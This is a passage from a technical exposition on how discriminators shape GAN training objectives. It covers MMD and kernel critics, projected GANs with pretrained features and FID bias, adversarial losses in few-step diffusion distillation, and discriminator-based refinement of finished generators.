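The critic rises near real examples and falls near generated ones, and the kernel determines what counts as near. Its score grows by $t$ times the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the integral probability metric for functions of norm at most 1 in the space that $k$ generates. If the critic restarts from $f_0=0$ before each generator update, the generator descends the squared MMD between the two samples. (Franceschi and colleagues give the objective as $t\cdot\mathrm{MMD}^2$, but it should be half that, because the frozen critic supplies only half of the derivative.)

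The architecture therefore fixes the kind of function the critic can become, and the training time fixes how steep it gets. Neither the inner maximum nor a Lipschitz constraint is involved. In the two-image example, let $k(A,A) = k(B,B) = 1$ and $k(A,B) = s$, so the squared MMD is $0.32(1-s)$. It is 0.32 if the network treats A and B as unrelated ($s = 0$) and 0.032 if $s = 0.9$, although the generator's error is the same in both cases.

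Franceschi and colleagues tested the account on eight Gaussians in the plane, moving the generated points freely instead of training a generator. Discriminators of ordinary width behaved much like infinitely wide ones. With the infinitely wide discriminator, the generated points matched the target exactly. ReLU networks without bias terms and a standard Gaussian-shaped kernel both did worse.

The account assumes a constant kernel, which means that the network's internal features do not change, whereas an image discriminator learns its features during training. It also omits the state that real critics carry from one update to the next. For least-squares GANs, where the discriminator fits the targets 1 and −1, training it to the optimum makes the generator's ideal loss constant on the sample, but the gradient need not vanish. Franceschi and colleagues left open what the generator then minimises,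 and did not treat critics with a Lipschitz constraint.

### The case for a limited discriminator

If the discriminator network shapes the distance, the network's limits may be useful. Huang, Berard and colleagues (2017) argued in *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling* that a distance defined by a network is a better objective than the JS divergence or the Wasserstein distance, not just an estimate of one that is easier to compute.

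Huang, Berard and colleagues drew an analogy with predicting many labels at once. Suppose each answer consists of 30 yes-or-no labels. A strict loss counts an answer as wrong unless all 30 are right, while a milder one measures the share of wrong labels. Osokin and colleagues had shown that, in the worst case, the number of training examples needed grows with the number of possible answers (here about a billion) under the strict loss, but only with the number of labels under the milder one, given some conditions on the model. The milder loss is easier to learn from because it distinguishes nearly right answers from completely wrong ones. Image generation has no agreed loss, and Huang, Berard and colleagues proposed that the discriminator can supply one. A convolutional discriminator, for instance, may be insensitive to small distortions of shape but still detect blur.

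Their experiments support parts of this:

- A generator trained on a smoothed Wasserstein distance between batches produced decent but blurry digits, and nothing meaningful on CIFAR-10.
- They collected 1,585 handwritten eights at 512×512 pixels. A Wasserstein GAN drew sharp eights, while a variational autoencoder, which maximises a bound on the likelihood of the data, drew blurry grey ones.
- They made images of five digits that always sum to 25, and trained on 80% of the 5,631 possible combinations. The GAN's sums clustered around 25 more tightly than the autoencoder's, and it also produced more of the combinations held out of training.

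The last two comparisons change the whole model, not just the size of the discriminator class. Only the first compares a critic network with the distance it replaces. That comparison uses batches, so sampling error may explain the failure as well as any other cause.

The harder question is who decides which differences matter. People write the loss for label prediction and can inspect it, but the GAN's critic had to learn in training that the digits sum to 25, and it did so imperfectly. Nobody can list the differences that a network with millions of parameters fails to detect. In an easy case from the same experiments, a linear critic could not distinguish clean digits from digits with added noise because it compares only averages. Corollary 3.2 and the pseudorandom generators of Chen and colleagues provide worse cases. The Wasserstein distance involves a similar but less visible choice,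 because it relies on pixel distances. The restricted approximability of Bai and colleagues is a more principled answer because it matches the discriminators to the errors that a given family of generators can make, but nobody has established it for realistic image models.

### Discriminators built on pretrained features

One way to choose which differences the discriminator detects is to use features from a network trained for another task. Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, pass real and generated images through a frozen image classifier and train small discriminators on the features from four of its layers. They proved that with ideal discriminators, an optimal generator matches the distribution of real features at each layer. If two different image distributions produce the same feature distribution at each layer, the objective has the same value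 for both.

Attaching discriminators directly to the features worked poorly, because the features are so informative that the discriminator easily tells real images from generated ones and the generator's gradient vanishes. Sauer and colleagues therefore mix the features with fixed random weights, first across the channels of a layer and then across layers, so that the discriminator cannot rely on a few prominent features. The next table gives the FID on 126,000 photographs of churches, divided by the FID of a GAN with an ordinary discriminator on pixels, so values below 1 are improvements.

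| Layers with a discriminator | No mixing | Channels mixed | Channels and layers mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Two shallowest | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Three shallowest | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| All four | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.24 |

The deep layers improved the images with feature mixing but made them worse without it. Projected GANs matched the best earlier FIDs up to 40 times faster, in under three hours instead of five days. The accuracy of the pretrained classifier did not predict the result, as a compact network gave an FID of 1.65 and a far larger one gave 12.38.

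FID also measures distance in the features of an ImageNet classifier, so a discriminator built on similar features may improve the score without improving the pictures. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) tested this on faces. A projected GAN and StyleGAN2 had similar FIDs, but the projected GAN's faces contained more artefacts. StyleGAN2 scored significantly better on a version of FID that uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which agreed with human judgement. Sauer and colleagues had tried to avoid this bias by using a different network from the one FID uses, and found that features from CLIP worked slightly better than ImageNet features from the same architecture. Even so, part of the projected GAN's FID gain on faces came from differences that people do not notice.

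The method may also reduce variety. *Exploiting Pre-trained Feature Networks for Generative Adversarial Networks in Audio-domain Loop Generation* (2022) applied it to short pieces of music. Training converged in about two hours instead of ten, but the output was slightly less diverse. The paper's tentative explanation is that the feature space is fixed.

### Adversarial losses in few-step diffusion models

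Distillation trains a copy of a diffusion model, the student, to make an image in one or a few network passes instead of many, and often adds a discriminator. The survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes discriminators that compare the student's images with real data or with the original model's output. It also describes a version that generates video in one step.

*NitroFusion2* (2026), a typical design, mixes each reference image $x$ and each student image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at the same level $t$, as $x_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$. Its discriminator is a frozen diffusion model with small trainable heads on the model's internal features, which *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes as common practice. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) similarly uses the frozen encoder of the original model.

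The noise makes the two distributions overlap, so the optimal logit is finite everywhere. Its gradient is then

$$\nabla a = \nabla\log P_{\text{real}} - \nabla\log P_G$$

for the noised distributions. Each term on the right is a score, the quantity that a diffusion model learns to estimate. As *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) explains, a rival method, score distillation, estimates the two scores with two diffusion networks and subtracts them, whereas a discriminator estimates the difference implicitly.

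The reference images can come from another model instead of photographs. "High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation" trains its discriminator on the output of an eight-step model, which can generate as many examples as training needs. The size of a fixed training set then no longer limits the comparison, but the student approaches that model's distribution, including its errors. Training can also aim at something other than closeness to the original model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDMD*, use the discriminator as a reward for reinforcement learning, and their four-step student beat the original 40-step model on a benchmark of how well images follow their prompts.

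Most of these methods combine the adversarial loss with others, but *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) uses only the non-saturating loss and a penalty on the discriminator's slope. Its one-step version of SDXL, a text-to-image model, reached an FID of 11.03, better than the many-step original. The discriminator's design mattered more than its size. Convolutional heads gave an FID of 19.02 with 24.8 million parameters and 21.52 with 54.8 million, while transformer heads with 54.3 million parameters and a controlled slope gave 14.54.

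ROAD also provides direct evidence that the generator removes the differences its own discriminator can detect and leaves others in place. Its discriminator first used one fixed random mixing of frozen features, as in a projected GAN. The images improved quickly and then slowly got worse, even with augmentation. When Li and colleagues swapped in a new random mixing without retraining the heads, the gap between the scores of real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. That alone proves little, since heads fitted to one mixing are unlikely to work with another, so they also trained a fresh linear classifier on the mixed features. From 2,500 steps on, the classifier separated real from generated images less well under the mixing used in training than under a new one, especially in the shallow layers. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline in image quality.

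### Correcting a finished generator

A discriminator can also improve a model after training. Husain, De Bortoli and Nock (2026), in *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, train the best discriminator in a class $\mathcal{F}$ against a finished model, then use it to reweight the model's distribution. With the usual classification loss, the weight of an image is $D/(1-D)$. In the two-image example, where the generator outputs A 40% of the time, the optimal discriminator gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1/3, which restores the correct 80% and 20%. A discriminator restricted to outputs between 0.4 and 0.6 gives weights of 1.5 and 2/3, which raises the share of A to 60%, halfway to the correct 80%.

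Let $P_{\text{ref}}$ be the refined distribution. Husain and colleagues proved that

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P_{\text{real}},P_{\text{ref}}) = D_{f,\mathcal F}(\hat P_{\text{real}},P_G) - I_f(P_{\text{ref}}:P_G)$$

The left side is the integral probability metric for the class. On the right, $D_{f,\mathcal F}$ is the lower bound on an f-divergence that the best discriminator in the class achieves, and $I_f$ is the f-divergence between the refined and the original model. The first term on the right never exceeds $d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P_{\text{real}},P_G)$, so refinement reduces the distance by at least $I_f$. The theorem assumes that adding a constant to a discriminator leaves it in the class, which makes the refinement weights average to 1. An ordinary network may not satisfy this assumption, in which case the refinement weights need rescaling.

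A diffusion model can apply the correction while it generates, by adding the gradient of $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ to its score at each step. Kim and colleagues introduced this method, called discriminator guidance, in 2022. Applying the correction separately at each noise level does not sample exactly from the refined distribution, though other methods can correct the error.

The bound gains a term for the Rademacher complexity of the discriminator class when it is stated for the population instead of the training sample. A richer class can correct more, but its corrections are less reliable on a limited dataset. Husain and colleagues therefore recommend regularised discriminators, though they ran no experiments. The guarantee is in $d_{\mathcal F}$, so it does not cover differences that no discriminator in the class detects. Reweighting also cannot add an image that the original model never produces.
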